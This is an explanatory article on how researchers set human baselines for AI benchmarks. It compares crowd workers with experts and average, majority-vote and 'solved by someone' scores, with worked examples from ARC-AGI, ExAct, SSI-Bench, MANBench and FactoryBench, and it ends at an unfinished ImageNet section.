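# Human baselines for AI benchmarks: setting them with crowd workers and experts, and reading the gap between people and models

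## Human baselines and the human-model gap

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on an AI benchmark under specified conditions. Researchers compare it with an AI model's score on the same questions, and the difference is the human-model gap. The practice is older than today's models. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019), a survey of language tests, described human performance as a common reference point for progress in machine intelligence.

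A benchmark is a set of items, which can be questions, tasks or game levels, and a metric, the rule that turns answers into a number. The most common metric is accuracy. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items.

Suppose a research group films a walk through a living room and writes 100 questions about it, such as which object stands nearest the window, how many chairs the camera passes, and whether someone on the sofa could see the lamp. Each question has four options, so someone guessing at random would get about 25 right, and the chance level is 25%. The group shows the video to 20 participants, who each answer all 100 questions. They get 1,840 of the 2,000 answers right, an accuracy of 92%. A model given the same video and questions answers 61 correctly, a score of 61%. The human baseline is 92%,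 and the human-model gap is 31 percentage points.

Without the participants' scores, a reader could not tell whether the model's 61% is a good result. If they had scored 64%, the model would look about as able as people, and the group would have reason to suspect its own questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives the same reason for collecting baselines in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance says that baselines help an evaluator tell whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor performance, and that they should be statistically robust.

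### What multimodal and embodied benchmarks test

The living-room test is a multimodal benchmark, which combines text with images, video or audio. In an embodied benchmark, an agent perceives and acts in a simulated or real space, or answers questions about moving through one. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists examples of both, including questions about videos (Video-MME-v2), spatial reasoning (VSI-Bench), navigation by instruction (Room-to-Room) and household tasks (ALFRED). In *RobotWorld* (2026), an embodied benchmark, five models attempted 84 physical tasks by calling robot tools. Each model received the goal, the tool documentation, the current observation and up to four earlier observations. The harness is the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. A score on such a benchmark reflects both the model and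 the harness.

These benchmarks often use items that their designers expect people to find easy. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bases its 388 items on textbooks for children under 12 and standardized tests of visual development. The items include following a line through a tangle and finding the figure that differs from the rest. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) consists of spatial puzzles that a player solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. One of its design rules is that the puzzles must be easy for people, and two of its authors played every task to confirm this.

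The claim that a test is easy for people is a guess until people outside the team that built it have taken it, and a low model score does not confirm it. A model may fail because it cannot work out the spatial relation in the picture, but it may also fail because the picture is too small, the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, and then people would fail too. On BabyVision, adults scored 94.1%, while the best model that Chen and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini3-Pro-Preview, scored 49.7%. The high adult score rules out faulty items as the cause of most of the model's errors.

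Participants are usually crowd workers or domain experts. Researchers pay crowd workers per task through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people answer benchmark questions about images, recruited 100 participants through Prolific. Domain experts have training or professional experience in the subject of the items, and researchers recruit them where lay people would mostly guess, for instance on chest X-rays.

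Scores from crowd workers and experts are not interchangeable, and neither group represents people in general. For comparisons with general human ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

### Four uses of a human score

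The least demanding use of a human baseline is to show that people can solve the items at all. In a solvability check, researchers see whether at least one participant got each item right. This is a poor measure of how well most people do. If exactly 8 of the 20 participants had solved each living-room question, every item would pass, but the average score would be 40%. Multiple-choice items can pass even when everyone guesses. If 20 people pick at random among four options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A convincing check on such items therefore needs more than one participant to answer each question correctly.

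Human scores also show which items are harder for people. Authors should measure this difficulty rather than assume it, as the BabyVision results show. In this test, built from material for children, adults scored 100% on matching an object to its shadow but only 80% on finding identical figures. The order of difficulty can differ for a model. Adults did worse at counting clusters (88.9%) than at matching shadows, whereas Gemini3-Pro-Preview did better at counting clusters (66.7%) than at matching shadows (54.4%).

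Question writers' difficulty labels are also not a reliable substitute for testing people. NIST compared these labels for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with difficulty estimates based on the answers of 22 language models, and found only a weak relationship. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. NIST leaves both explanations open, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which applies.

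Most readers think of human baselines as a way to measure the human-model gap. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a test of predictive spatial reasoning for models that take both images and text, reports a human score of 87.2%, a best model score of 58.0% and a chance level of 25.9%. The gap is 29.2 points, and the best model has covered 32.1 of the 61.3 points between chance and the human score, a little over half. The chance level matters even more at the bottom of the table, where models specially trained for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%. Without it, a reader might mistake scores close to guessing for a modest skill.

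A model can score above the human average and can also succeed where most people fail, so the average is not an upper bound for models, although *SpaceCast-Bench* describes its human score as one. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models and a group of people on 960 image questions. Each model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most participants got wrong, even when the participants had read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked.

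The gap also changes over time, because model scores change much faster than human scores. Chen and colleagues measured a gap of 44.4 points on BabyVision in January 2026. In *ResVision* (2026), published that November, four models averaged about 44% on the same benchmark when they answered directly, and about 72% with a method for resizing and inspecting the images. Measured against the original adult score, the method narrowed the average gap from about 50 points to about 23, even though the underlying models and the human baseline were the same. A gap therefore describes one group of people and one model in one harness, and readers need to know which ones were compared to judge how far AI is behind humans.

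Finally, people use human scores to call a model "human-level" or "superhuman". A prominent example is a chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The chart covers 11 benchmarks, some of them back to 2012. It shows each year's best model score as a percentage of the human score, so the human baseline is a single line at 100%, and 105% means 5% better than the baseline. The living-room model would be at 61 ÷ 92, or 66%. By the end of 2025, the best models had met or passed the human baseline on older tests such as ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and had reached or approached it on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images. They remained below it on OSWorld, where an agent operates a computer, though the best benchmark score, 66.3%, was within 6 points of the human score.

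The chart shows the overall trend across many tests fairly well, but it is a weaker guide to how models compare with people on any one test, because dividing the model's score by the human score discards information. A model that scores 55% against a human score of 50% appears at 110%, while one that scores 95% against 90% appears at about 106%. Both lead by five percentage points, but the second appears lower even though it makes half as many errors as the people do. The single line also merges 11 separate baselines and doesn't show who the people were or how they were tested.

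Human scores are often used to support claims that their authors never intended. Kang and colleagues retested people on samples from three image benchmarks with published human scores, and note that the original authors had meant those scores only to show that the tasks were solvable. (About half of the 101 benchmark papers they audited have no human score.) Within a year, human results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, have been used both to show solvability and to compare a model with people. R&D World reports that human testing showed every environment to be solvable. Later, in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, described the model as "effectively reaching human parity". His evidence was that it had used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Parity is a much stronger claim than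 solvability, and it needs a human score that represents more than at least one person's ability to finish the game.

Even when the human score is sound, a model that beats it may not have the skill being tested. Storks and colleagues point out that it may have exploited regularities in the data instead. For example, on the first release of VQA, an early benchmark of questions about images, models could answer up to 48% of the validation questions without seeing the image. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims of superhuman performance on language benchmarks and found problems in the data, the metrics and the way people had produced the human answers. It concluded that there was no real evidence that either models or people were better. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the objection also applies to stronger models because it concerns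 how models are compared with people.

Burnell and colleagues propose defining "human-level" more exactly, by the percentage of people in the sample whom a system outperforms. A system above the median matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone in it. This can give a very different result from comparing the system with the average. Suppose 11 of the 20 living-room participants scored 96% and the other nine scored about 87%, so that the average was again 92%. A model that scored 93% would be "above the human baseline", even though more than half of the participants outscored it.

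### The order of the work

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science observes that an evaluation's purpose shapes every later decision, and the same holds for a human baseline. Benchmark developers first decide what the score has to show, and therefore whether they need an average over participants, a majority vote or an expert's score. They then recruit crowd workers, other lay people or domain experts to suit that purpose, and arrange pay, instructions and checks so that participants make a real effort and do not use an AI model to answer the questions. Next, they give people and models the same images and questions under conditions as similar as possible. Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. On embodied tasks, the conditions to match also include what people and models can see and how they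 move. The developers score both with the same metric and review the human results item by item to find out which tasks are hard and which are faulty. They calculate the gap and its uncertainty only after this review, then judge whether the gap supports the claim they want to make. Finally, they publish the score together with who took part and under what conditions, so that others can tell whether it is fit for reuse.

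## Deciding what the human score has to show

Benchmark authors use human scores to support four claims: that somebody can solve an item, that a typical person gets a certain score, that a trained expert gets a certain score, or that nobody could do better. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. The claim determines who has to take part, how many people have to try each item, and whether any one person has to answer every item.

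### Several scores from one table of answers

Suppose five people answer the same ten items, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
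| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Number correct | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

The mean is 30 correct answers out of 50, or 60%. Three or more people got each of items 1 to 7 right, so a majority vote scores 70%. The best individual scores 80%. Nine items have at least two correct answers, which gives 90%, and every item has at least one, which gives 100%. A model that scored 75% would be 15 points ahead of the average participant and 25 points behind the "solved by someone" score.

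A majority vote usually beats the average voter when most people are right more often than not. If five people answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

On items that each person gets right 40% of the time, the same vote is right 32% of the time. Voting also helps less when people make the same mistakes. If all five always gave the same answer, the vote would be no more accurate than one person. With more than two answer options, the most common answer can be correct even when only two of the five chose it. Researchers who report a vote therefore need to state the rule they used and how they broke ties.

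The "solved by at least k people" score rises quickly with the size of the group. If each person has a 40% chance of solving an item, the chance that at least one of five people solves it is 92%. The score means little unless readers know how many people tried. It also depends on the answer key. A group can vote without the key, but if five people give five different answers, they need it to tell which of them solved the item.

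### The human scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles made of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver works out the rule and builds the output grid for one or more new grids, and a model gets two attempts. Someone is very unlikely to guess a whole grid correctly, so if even one or two people solve a puzzle, that is good evidence that a person can do it.

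When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second benchmark, it published two human scores for each.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least 2 humans) | 98% | 100% |
| Human panel (average) | 64.2% | 60% |

ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder for people than its predecessor, although the panel scores in the top row make it look slightly easier. The two scores are not comparable because they come from different kinds of test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that people could solve many of the older puzzles almost instantly, whereas the new ones took their participants 2.7 minutes on average.

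The 98% has two possible origins. A critic, in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, takes it to be the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people took that test, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. But in a note to its table, ARC Prize says the ARC-AGI-1 panel was tested on the public evaluation set, and the figures there closely match those from a separate study of crowd workers.

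In that study, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most received five puzzles, chosen at random from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and had three attempts at each. About ten people completed each evaluation puzzle, with these results:

| Attempts allowed | Average participant | Solved by at least one person |
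|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

ARC Prize's average human score of 64.2% comes from people who had three attempts, one more than the models had. With two attempts, the average would have been 60.2%. ARC Prize's 98% is probably the two-attempt figure of 97.8%, rounded. If so, a task counted as solved when one person solved it, and the heading "at least 2 humans" is wrong for ARC-AGI-1. Whether a task needed one solver or two to count, 98% is not a typical person's score.

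In the H-ARC data, the average also depended more on test conditions than the "solved by someone" score did. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the average by 16 points but the "solved by someone" score by only 3. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles did not finish the set. The average fell to 55.9% when LeGris and colleagues counted the missing puzzles as failures, and rose to 68.9% when they counted them as successes. A best-individual score would be useless here, because a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried.

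For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation ran its own study, in which 407 members of the public worked on puzzles in a conference room. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its grids within their first two attempts. About a third of the puzzles tested had more than one grid to complete. The 100% human score means that every puzzle in the benchmark passed this rule.

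According to a web summary of the study, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people on average attempted each puzzle. A puzzle that two people out of nine solved would pass, so the average score could be as low as 22% even with the reported 100%. The 100% also doesn't show that any one person could solve the whole set. Participants attempted about 33 grids each, and the critic knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

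Estimates of the average participant's score on ARC-AGI-2 range from about 50% to 75%, mostly because they cover different puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report a 62% success rate over all attempted grids, including those from puzzles the ARC Prize Foundation later dropped. They also report 66% for all attempts on the puzzles that were kept, and 75% when they aggregate the results by puzzle. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave 66% as the score of "the average person" in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*.

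The critic's estimate is lower because it covers only the semi-private puzzles. A chart in the technical report shows that an average of about 4.8 people solved each one. Dividing by nine participants gives 53%, and by ten gives 48%. The critic suspects that easier training puzzles raise the 75% figure. The critic's estimate is rough because it relies on a value read off a chart and divides one average by another, but it covers the puzzles used to test models. ARC Prize's launch table gives 60% for the same set. A typical participant therefore solved between about half and three-fifths of the semi-private puzzles.

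Even that range may understate what the participants could do. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so, as the critic points out, they could earn more by leaving a hard puzzle and trying another. The study counted any puzzle that a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so it recorded many of these skips as failures.

The word "panel" has also misled readers about who the participants were. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, attributes the 100% to "expert panels". The participants were not experts, so the study can't support a claim about trained experts. Chollet and colleagues also found no clear link between participants' scores and their technical or mathematical background.

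### What "surpassed the human baseline" meant

Models passed the average human score on these benchmarks long before they approached the panel score. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues write that it surpassed "the nominal human baseline for the first time". That score was well above the crowd workers' average of 64.2%, but 10 points below the panel score of 98% that ARC Prize published a few months later.

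The critic announced that models had passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 when a version of Gemini 3 Pro with an added harness scored 54%. That was 1 point above the critic's own estimate for the average participant, but 6 points below ARC Prize's average and 46 below its panel score. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are far above the average participant's. Astra also scored just above the panel on ARC-AGI-1, but it scored below the panel on ARC-AGI-2, where the panel's score is 100% and no model can exceed it.

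ARC Prize chose this kind of score because it wants puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and it will consider artificial general intelligence achieved when nobody can find any more of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and that goal. The average score doesn't matter for this purpose, because if two members of the public solve a puzzle within two attempts and no model can, the models lack some ability that people have, even if seven other people gave up. LeGris and colleagues add that an average reflects what an online worker does at a given rate of pay. They expect evidence that people can solve the puzzles at all to hold up for longer.

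This is a good argument for testing whether each puzzle is solvable, but not for listing the result beside the scores of individual models. ARC Prize writes in its testing policy that it compares AI performance with a human baseline and tries to give people and models exactly the same procedure. Each person did get two attempts at a puzzle, like a model. But the panel gets credit for a puzzle if any two of its nine or ten members solve it, with 18 to 20 attempts between them, whereas ARC Prize scores a model on a single run. A fair comparison would match one run with one person. ARC Prize has since moved part of the way towards this on ARC-AGI-3. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it kept the two-person rule for solvability but now compares a model's efficiency with that of the median player instead of the second-best.

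Models have exceeded the human average on ARC-AGI-2, too. The critic considered whether that average was low because many puzzles have several equally valid answers, so that even a perfect solver would need luck, or because the puzzles are hard. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are ambiguous, which is one reason it allows two attempts. But a model could hardly reach 95.0% if a large share of the answers depended on luck, so difficulty is now the better explanation.

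### Averages, votes and best scores on multimodal tests

The choice of human score can reverse the sign of the human-model gap. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and models can tell if two people in conversation already know each other. It has 96 clips of 20 seconds, half showing strangers, so chance is 50%. About 90 crowd workers took part for each format (text, audio, or video with sound), and 25 to 35 of them judged each clip. The paper reports scores for the average rater, the majority vote and the best model tested.

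| Format | Average rater | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

On video, the best model scores 5.8 points above the average rater and 5.2 points below the vote. One could truthfully report that the model beats people or that it trails them, but neither claim would be very secure. Girard and colleagues used only 96 clips and found no statistically reliable difference between the vote and the best model in any format.

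The video vote also gained much less than it would have if the raters' errors were independent. If each of 31 people independently had a 60.9% chance of judging any clip correctly, their majority would be right on about 89% of the clips. The actual majority was right on 71.9%, so some clips must have misled most of the people who watched them. Adding more raters would not correct such errors, and for the same reason the majority vote is not simply a more precise measure of what one person can do.

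*MANBench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both an average and a best human score on 1,314 multiple-choice questions about images, in nine categories. The 575 participants averaged 62.3%, and the score labelled "Human (Best)" is 90.9%. The model InternVL2.5-78B-MPO scored 59.8%, 2.5 points below the human average and about 31 below the best.

The 90.9% almost certainly combines the scores of more than one person. It equals the average of the best scores in the nine categories, weighted by the number of questions in each. Answering the whole benchmark would have taken about ten hours, so Zhou and colleagues split it into ten parts of about 131 questions and gave each participant only some of them.

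Luck also raises the best score when many people each answer a few questions. One part of MANBench has about 15 questions per category, and would have about 57 participants if people were divided evenly among the parts. Suppose each of the 57 had a 62% chance of answering any question correctly. There would be about an 89% chance that at least one of them got 13 or more of the 15 questions in a category right, a score of at least 87%. A researcher who wants to know how well the best people do should use one set of questions to identify them and another to test them.

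### Matching the score to the claim

The way researchers combine people's answers into a human score should match the claim the score supports. Individual scores are needed for a claim about how well a person performs, while a claim about what people can do at all requires counting how many people solved each task.

| Claim | Score to report | What else readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can solve this item | Solved by at least k people | k, how many people tried, attempts allowed, and the chance of a lucky guess |
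| A typical person scores this much | Mean of individual scores | Who the participants were, and results on the same items the model took |
| A trained expert scores this much | Mean of individual experts' scores | The experts' qualifications in the subject |
| Nobody could do better | No human score is enough | Evidence about the items, such as the share with wrong or ambiguous answers |

No human score can establish a benchmark's ceiling, because the next participant might do better. The ceiling has to come from the test itself. If the answer key is wrong for 5 items in 100, for example, someone who solves every item correctly will score 95%.

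A majority vote shows what a group of a given size can do, so it is best compared with a vote among the same number of model runs. If a paper has room for only one human score beside a single model run, that score should be the mean, and the text should give the number of items that at least two people solved.

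## Recruiting crowd workers, other lay people or domain experts

An average human score describes the people who took the test, so benchmark developers have to choose whom to test, usually from crowd workers, other lay people they recruit themselves, and domain experts. This choice changes the human baseline by 20 points on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Developers can measure this difference by giving the same sample of items to lay people and experts.

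### What each group's score stands for

Platforms can supply many crowd workers quickly, but these workers chose to join the platform and then chose the task, so their score represents people who do paid tasks online rather than the public. To get the representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues recommend, developers need to set quotas for age, education and other characteristics.

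Other lay people include students, colleagues and members of the public who come to a test site, as the ARC-AGI-2 participants did. A researcher can watch them work and notice when the screen confuses them, but they tend to live near the researchers and, at a university, to be young and well educated. Members of the benchmark team are the weakest choice because they know how the items were made, so their answers are at best evidence that the items can be solved.

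Experts' scores show what people with training can do, but only if the training fits the items. A bicycle mechanic, for example, is a lay person on questions about piano technique. The word "expert" also covers very different levels of skill. One of the benchmarks below required more than ten years of experience, while another compared lay people with participants who had a basic engineering background. If a report says only "human experts", readers can't tell what training or how much experience those people had.

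### What the groups cost

MERA Multi, a Russian benchmark with 18 tasks on images, audio and video, offers a rare comparison of what crowd workers and experts cost. In *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025) used crowd workers by default and added experts, who had not helped create the datasets, where specialist knowledge was required. For three datasets, the paper lists both groups' costs and how often their members agreed with each other. The table below shows the cost per answer, which is the total cost divided by the number of answers.

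| Dataset | Group | Answers per item | Total cost | Cost per answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | Crowd | 5 | $120 | 5.9 cents | 90.4% |
| Natural science | Experts | 3 | $123 | 10.2 cents | 96.7% |
| School science | Crowd | 5 | $1,294 | 14.8 cents | 67.6% |
| School science | Experts | 3 | $1,271 | 24.2 cents | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | Crowd | 5 | $215 | 1.4 cents | 85.0% |
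| Mathematics | Experts | 5 | $1,364 | 9.2 cents | 83.1% |

On the two science datasets, three expert answers cost about as much as five crowd answers. In mathematics, an expert answer cost more than six times as much as a crowd answer, but this ratio is uncertain because the paper also gives an expert price of $2.29 per item, which does not fit its own total. These prices reflect Russian wages. ExAct, an American video benchmark described below, paid its expert reviewers $50 an hour, about five times what MERA Multi's science experts earned.

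The supply of specialists, as well as money, can limit how many expert answers a baseline includes. Chervyakov and colleagues collected three expert answers per item on the science datasets, instead of the usual five, because there were few available specialists in narrow fields who had not already worked on the data.

Experts agreed with each other much more often than crowd workers did on school science, but slightly less often on mathematics. This is weak evidence that expertise mattered more for school science, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

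MERA Multi used only crowd workers, not experts, to set the human baseline for UniScienceVQA, a set of university-level science questions. Their combined answers scored 0.13 out of 1, and they agreed with each other just 45% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 on the same scale, which shows only that the model did better on university science than people who had mostly not studied it. Chervyakov and colleagues label the 0.13 as a crowd score, but they also include it in the average human score for all 11 image datasets, which is 0.80 and would be 0.86 without it. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell that it mixes experts with crowd workers, or that one dataset lowers it this much.

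### Testing both groups on the same items

Chervyakov and colleagues decided in advance which datasets needed experts. That is reasonable for university physics, but it is harder to judge whether a question about a dance step or a steel bridge needs a specialist. The developers can settle this with a small trial, giving perhaps 100 items, with equal numbers from each category, to several lay people and several experts who had no part in writing or reviewing them. Both groups get the same instructions, examples and time.

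If each item takes a minute, five experts at $50 an hour would cost about $417, and ten crowd workers at $12 an hour would cost $200. For a little over $600, the developers would learn whether they need experts for the other items. The results can fall into three patterns.

| Lay people | Experts | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | About the same | The items need no specialist knowledge, or the instructions supply it | Test lay people |
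| Lower score | Clearly higher | The items draw on training or experience | Report both scores |
| Low score | About as low | The items are ambiguous or very hard, the answer key is wrong, or the experts have the wrong specialism | Inspect the items before testing more people |

The comparison should also cover each category separately. If experts lead by 30 points on a fifth of the items and not at all on the rest, the overall difference is only 6 points, and the developers could conclude that expertise hardly matters.

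### ExAct: experts lead by 20 points

*EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested people on short videos of skilled physical activity, such as a basketball shot, a bicycle repair or a violin passage. For each of the 3,521 items, the participant picks which of five comments on the performance fits the video, so the chance level is 20%. The correct comments come from coaches and other specialists who had described the recordings for an earlier dataset, Ego-Exo4D. GPT-4o shortened these comments and wrote the false alternatives, for example by changing "elbow is too low" to "grip is too tight".

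The experts were coaches and professionals with more than ten years' experience in the activity. The non-experts had no professional expertise in it, but could include keen amateurs. GPT-4o was the best of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Domain | Non-experts | Experts | Difference | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 63.0% | 82.1% | 19.1 | 43.5% |
| Bike repair | 55.0% | 81.2% | 26.2 | 52.8% |
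| Cooking | 66.6% | 80.3% | 13.7 | 46.3% |
| Health | 71.4% | 87.1% | 15.7 | 53.3% |
| Music | 59.2% | 80.2% | 21.0 | 33.9% |
| Dance | 59.2% | 81.6% | 22.3 | 46.7% |
| All items | 61.9% | 82.0% | 20.2 | 44.7% |

Experts scored above 80% in every domain, and about 95% on soccer and bouldering. Yi and colleagues report that non-experts scored 60 to 70%, although the non-experts' scores by domain range from 55% to 71%. In 2025, the best model tested, GPT-4o, trailed experts by 37 points overall and people without professional training by 17. The non-experts' lead is much less certain in bike repair, where they were only about 2 points ahead.

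One figure in the table is probably wrong. The non-experts have the same score, 59.22%, in music and dance. The percentages in the other rows imply how many items each domain contains. Weighted by those item counts, the non-experts' domain scores average 62.5%, not the reported 61.9%. A music score of 54.1% would produce the reported average, so someone may have copied the dance score into the music column. If so, experts led by about 26 points in music, as much as in bike repair.

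The 20-point lead is good evidence that many of these items require training, but it does not mean that lay people were mostly guessing. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random among the five options, non-experts knew the answer to about 52% of the items and experts to about 78%. On that rough model, only about a quarter of the items separated the groups, and the rest were either clear to most people or hard for specialists too.

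The differences are smallest in cooking and health, perhaps because many people cook and because the health items include COVID-19 safety, which the public had recently been taught. The size of the lead therefore depends on both what lay people know and how difficult the items are for a specialist.

An expert's score on ExAct also measures agreement with another expert, because the correct answers come from specialists' comments. The 18% of items that experts missed may reflect mistakes, details too small to see in the clip, and disagreements between good coaches. Before release, specialists removed items in which the video did not support the correct comment or also supported a false one. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it probably also raised the expert score by removing many of the items on which specialists disagreed.

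The paper does not state how many people produced either score. In nearly every domain, the percentages correspond to a whole number of correct items, which suggests that each group gave one answer per item. If so, the results cannot show how much individual coaches differ.

### SSI-Bench: expertise makes almost no difference

SSI-Bench has a more technical subject than ExAct, but it gave the opposite result. To build it, Yang, Lin and colleagues (*Thinking in Structures*, 2026) collected photographs of roofs, bridges, towers and other structures, and wrote 1,000 questions in which the task is to put three or four parts in order. A participant might rank four beams by their height above the ground, or rank pairs of beams by the number of connections between them. Only a completely correct order counts, and the chance level is 12.9%.

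The main human score is 91.6%, from six adults with basic structural knowledge, and the best model tested scored 33.6%. To check whether the gap reflects the participants' engineering knowledge, Yang and colleagues gave 100 of the questions, ten from each category, to people with no background in structural engineering. These people first had an introduction of less than ten minutes to basic ideas about structures. They scored 91%, against 92% for participants with a basic engineering background on the same questions.

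The groups' scores differed by one question in 100 overall, and by no more than one question in ten in any category. The lay participants did better in some categories and worse in others. A sample of 100 cannot rule out a real difference of a few points, but a 20-point lead like the one on ExAct would very probably have shown up. The items test whether people can picture a structure in three dimensions, and most adults seem able to do that well enough.

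The instructions help to explain the result. They average about 2,000 characters and define terms such as "hop distance" and "cycle length", so participants do not need to know them beforehand. The ExAct questions, by contrast, do not describe good bowing technique for a lay person. Specialist subject matter is therefore a poor guide to whether a test needs specialists.

The SSI-Bench comparison has two weak points. The ten-minute introduction may have closed a gap, so the 91% score applies to lay people who have had brief instruction. The comparison group had only a basic background, and experienced structural engineers might score higher, though by at most 9 points because lay people already scored 91%.

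It is also unclear how many answers the main score is based on. One part of the paper says that the six adults answered the entire benchmark, and another says that they completed it collectively. The published scores support the second version, because they correspond to whole numbers of correct answers in all ten categories (916 in total), as one answer per question would produce. If all six people had answered every question, the average number of correct answers would almost certainly be a fraction in some categories. The 91.6% is still a reasonable estimate of how such a group performs, but it is based on about 1,000 answers, not 6,000.

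### Small and close-knit groups of experts

When a trial shows that experts are needed, researchers can be tempted to ask only the one or two at hand. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about sensor recordings from industrial robots, used a single robotics expert, who answered 60 of its nearly 70,000 items. The expert could use any software except language models. The benchmark has four levels of questions. Level 1 covers what the robot is doing, level 2 what follows from an event such as a collision, level 3 what would have happened if a fault had occurred, and level 4 how to diagnose and fix faults. The expert was not tested on level 4.

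| Level | Expert | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current state) | 0.962 | 0.712 |
| 2 (effect of an event) | 0.980 | 0.662 |
| 3 (hypothetical fault) | 0.625 | At least as high as the expert |

The expert's scores on the first two levels show that someone can work out nearly all the sampled answers from the data. One person's success is enough to show this, but it does not show how well robotics experts do in general. A score of 0.80 from the next expert would be consistent with these results.

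A second and third expert would have helped most at Level 3. *FactoryBench* attributes the 0.625 to a lack of good tools for predicting hypothetical outcomes, not to faulty items. That may be right, but the expert may also have been weak at this kind of question. The answer key may be at fault too, because a robot cannot repeat a run exactly, and the benchmark takes its answers from a second run that only resembles the first. If five experts had made the same errors, the items or the tools would be the likely cause, whereas widely differing scores would have suggested a problem with the individual expert.

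Some of the expert's lead over models at level 1 may come from the expert's software tools. In a separate trial, a numerical tool improved GPT-5.1's results by about 20 points on the level 1 question types that used it.

*FactoryBench* keeps its human score separate from two other kinds of expert evidence. It publishes worked solutions to 102 items, and reports that an independent solver reproduced 19 of 20 stored answers without seeing them. The worked solutions help readers check the answer key, but they aren't attempts under test conditions.

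Causal Plan, an embodied benchmark, drew its experts from the project's own pool and collected one answer per item. People close to a project may know how its questions are usually built, or share its view of what counts as a good plan, and either would raise their score for reasons that have little to do with expertise. Having only one answer per item also makes it hard to tell a careless mistake from a bad question. The developers warn that the difference between the experts and the models is not a calibrated gap. The expert score can still support the claim that knowledgeable people can do most of the tasks, but it should not appear in a headline about how far models are behind specialists.

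Experts from outside the project may know the subject well but still lose points because the task is new to them. TasteVal's developers therefore paid their experts for time to prepare. This is a better solution than recruiting insiders, provided that the practice items are separate from the test and the developers report preparation time with the score.

### The ImageNet human error rate

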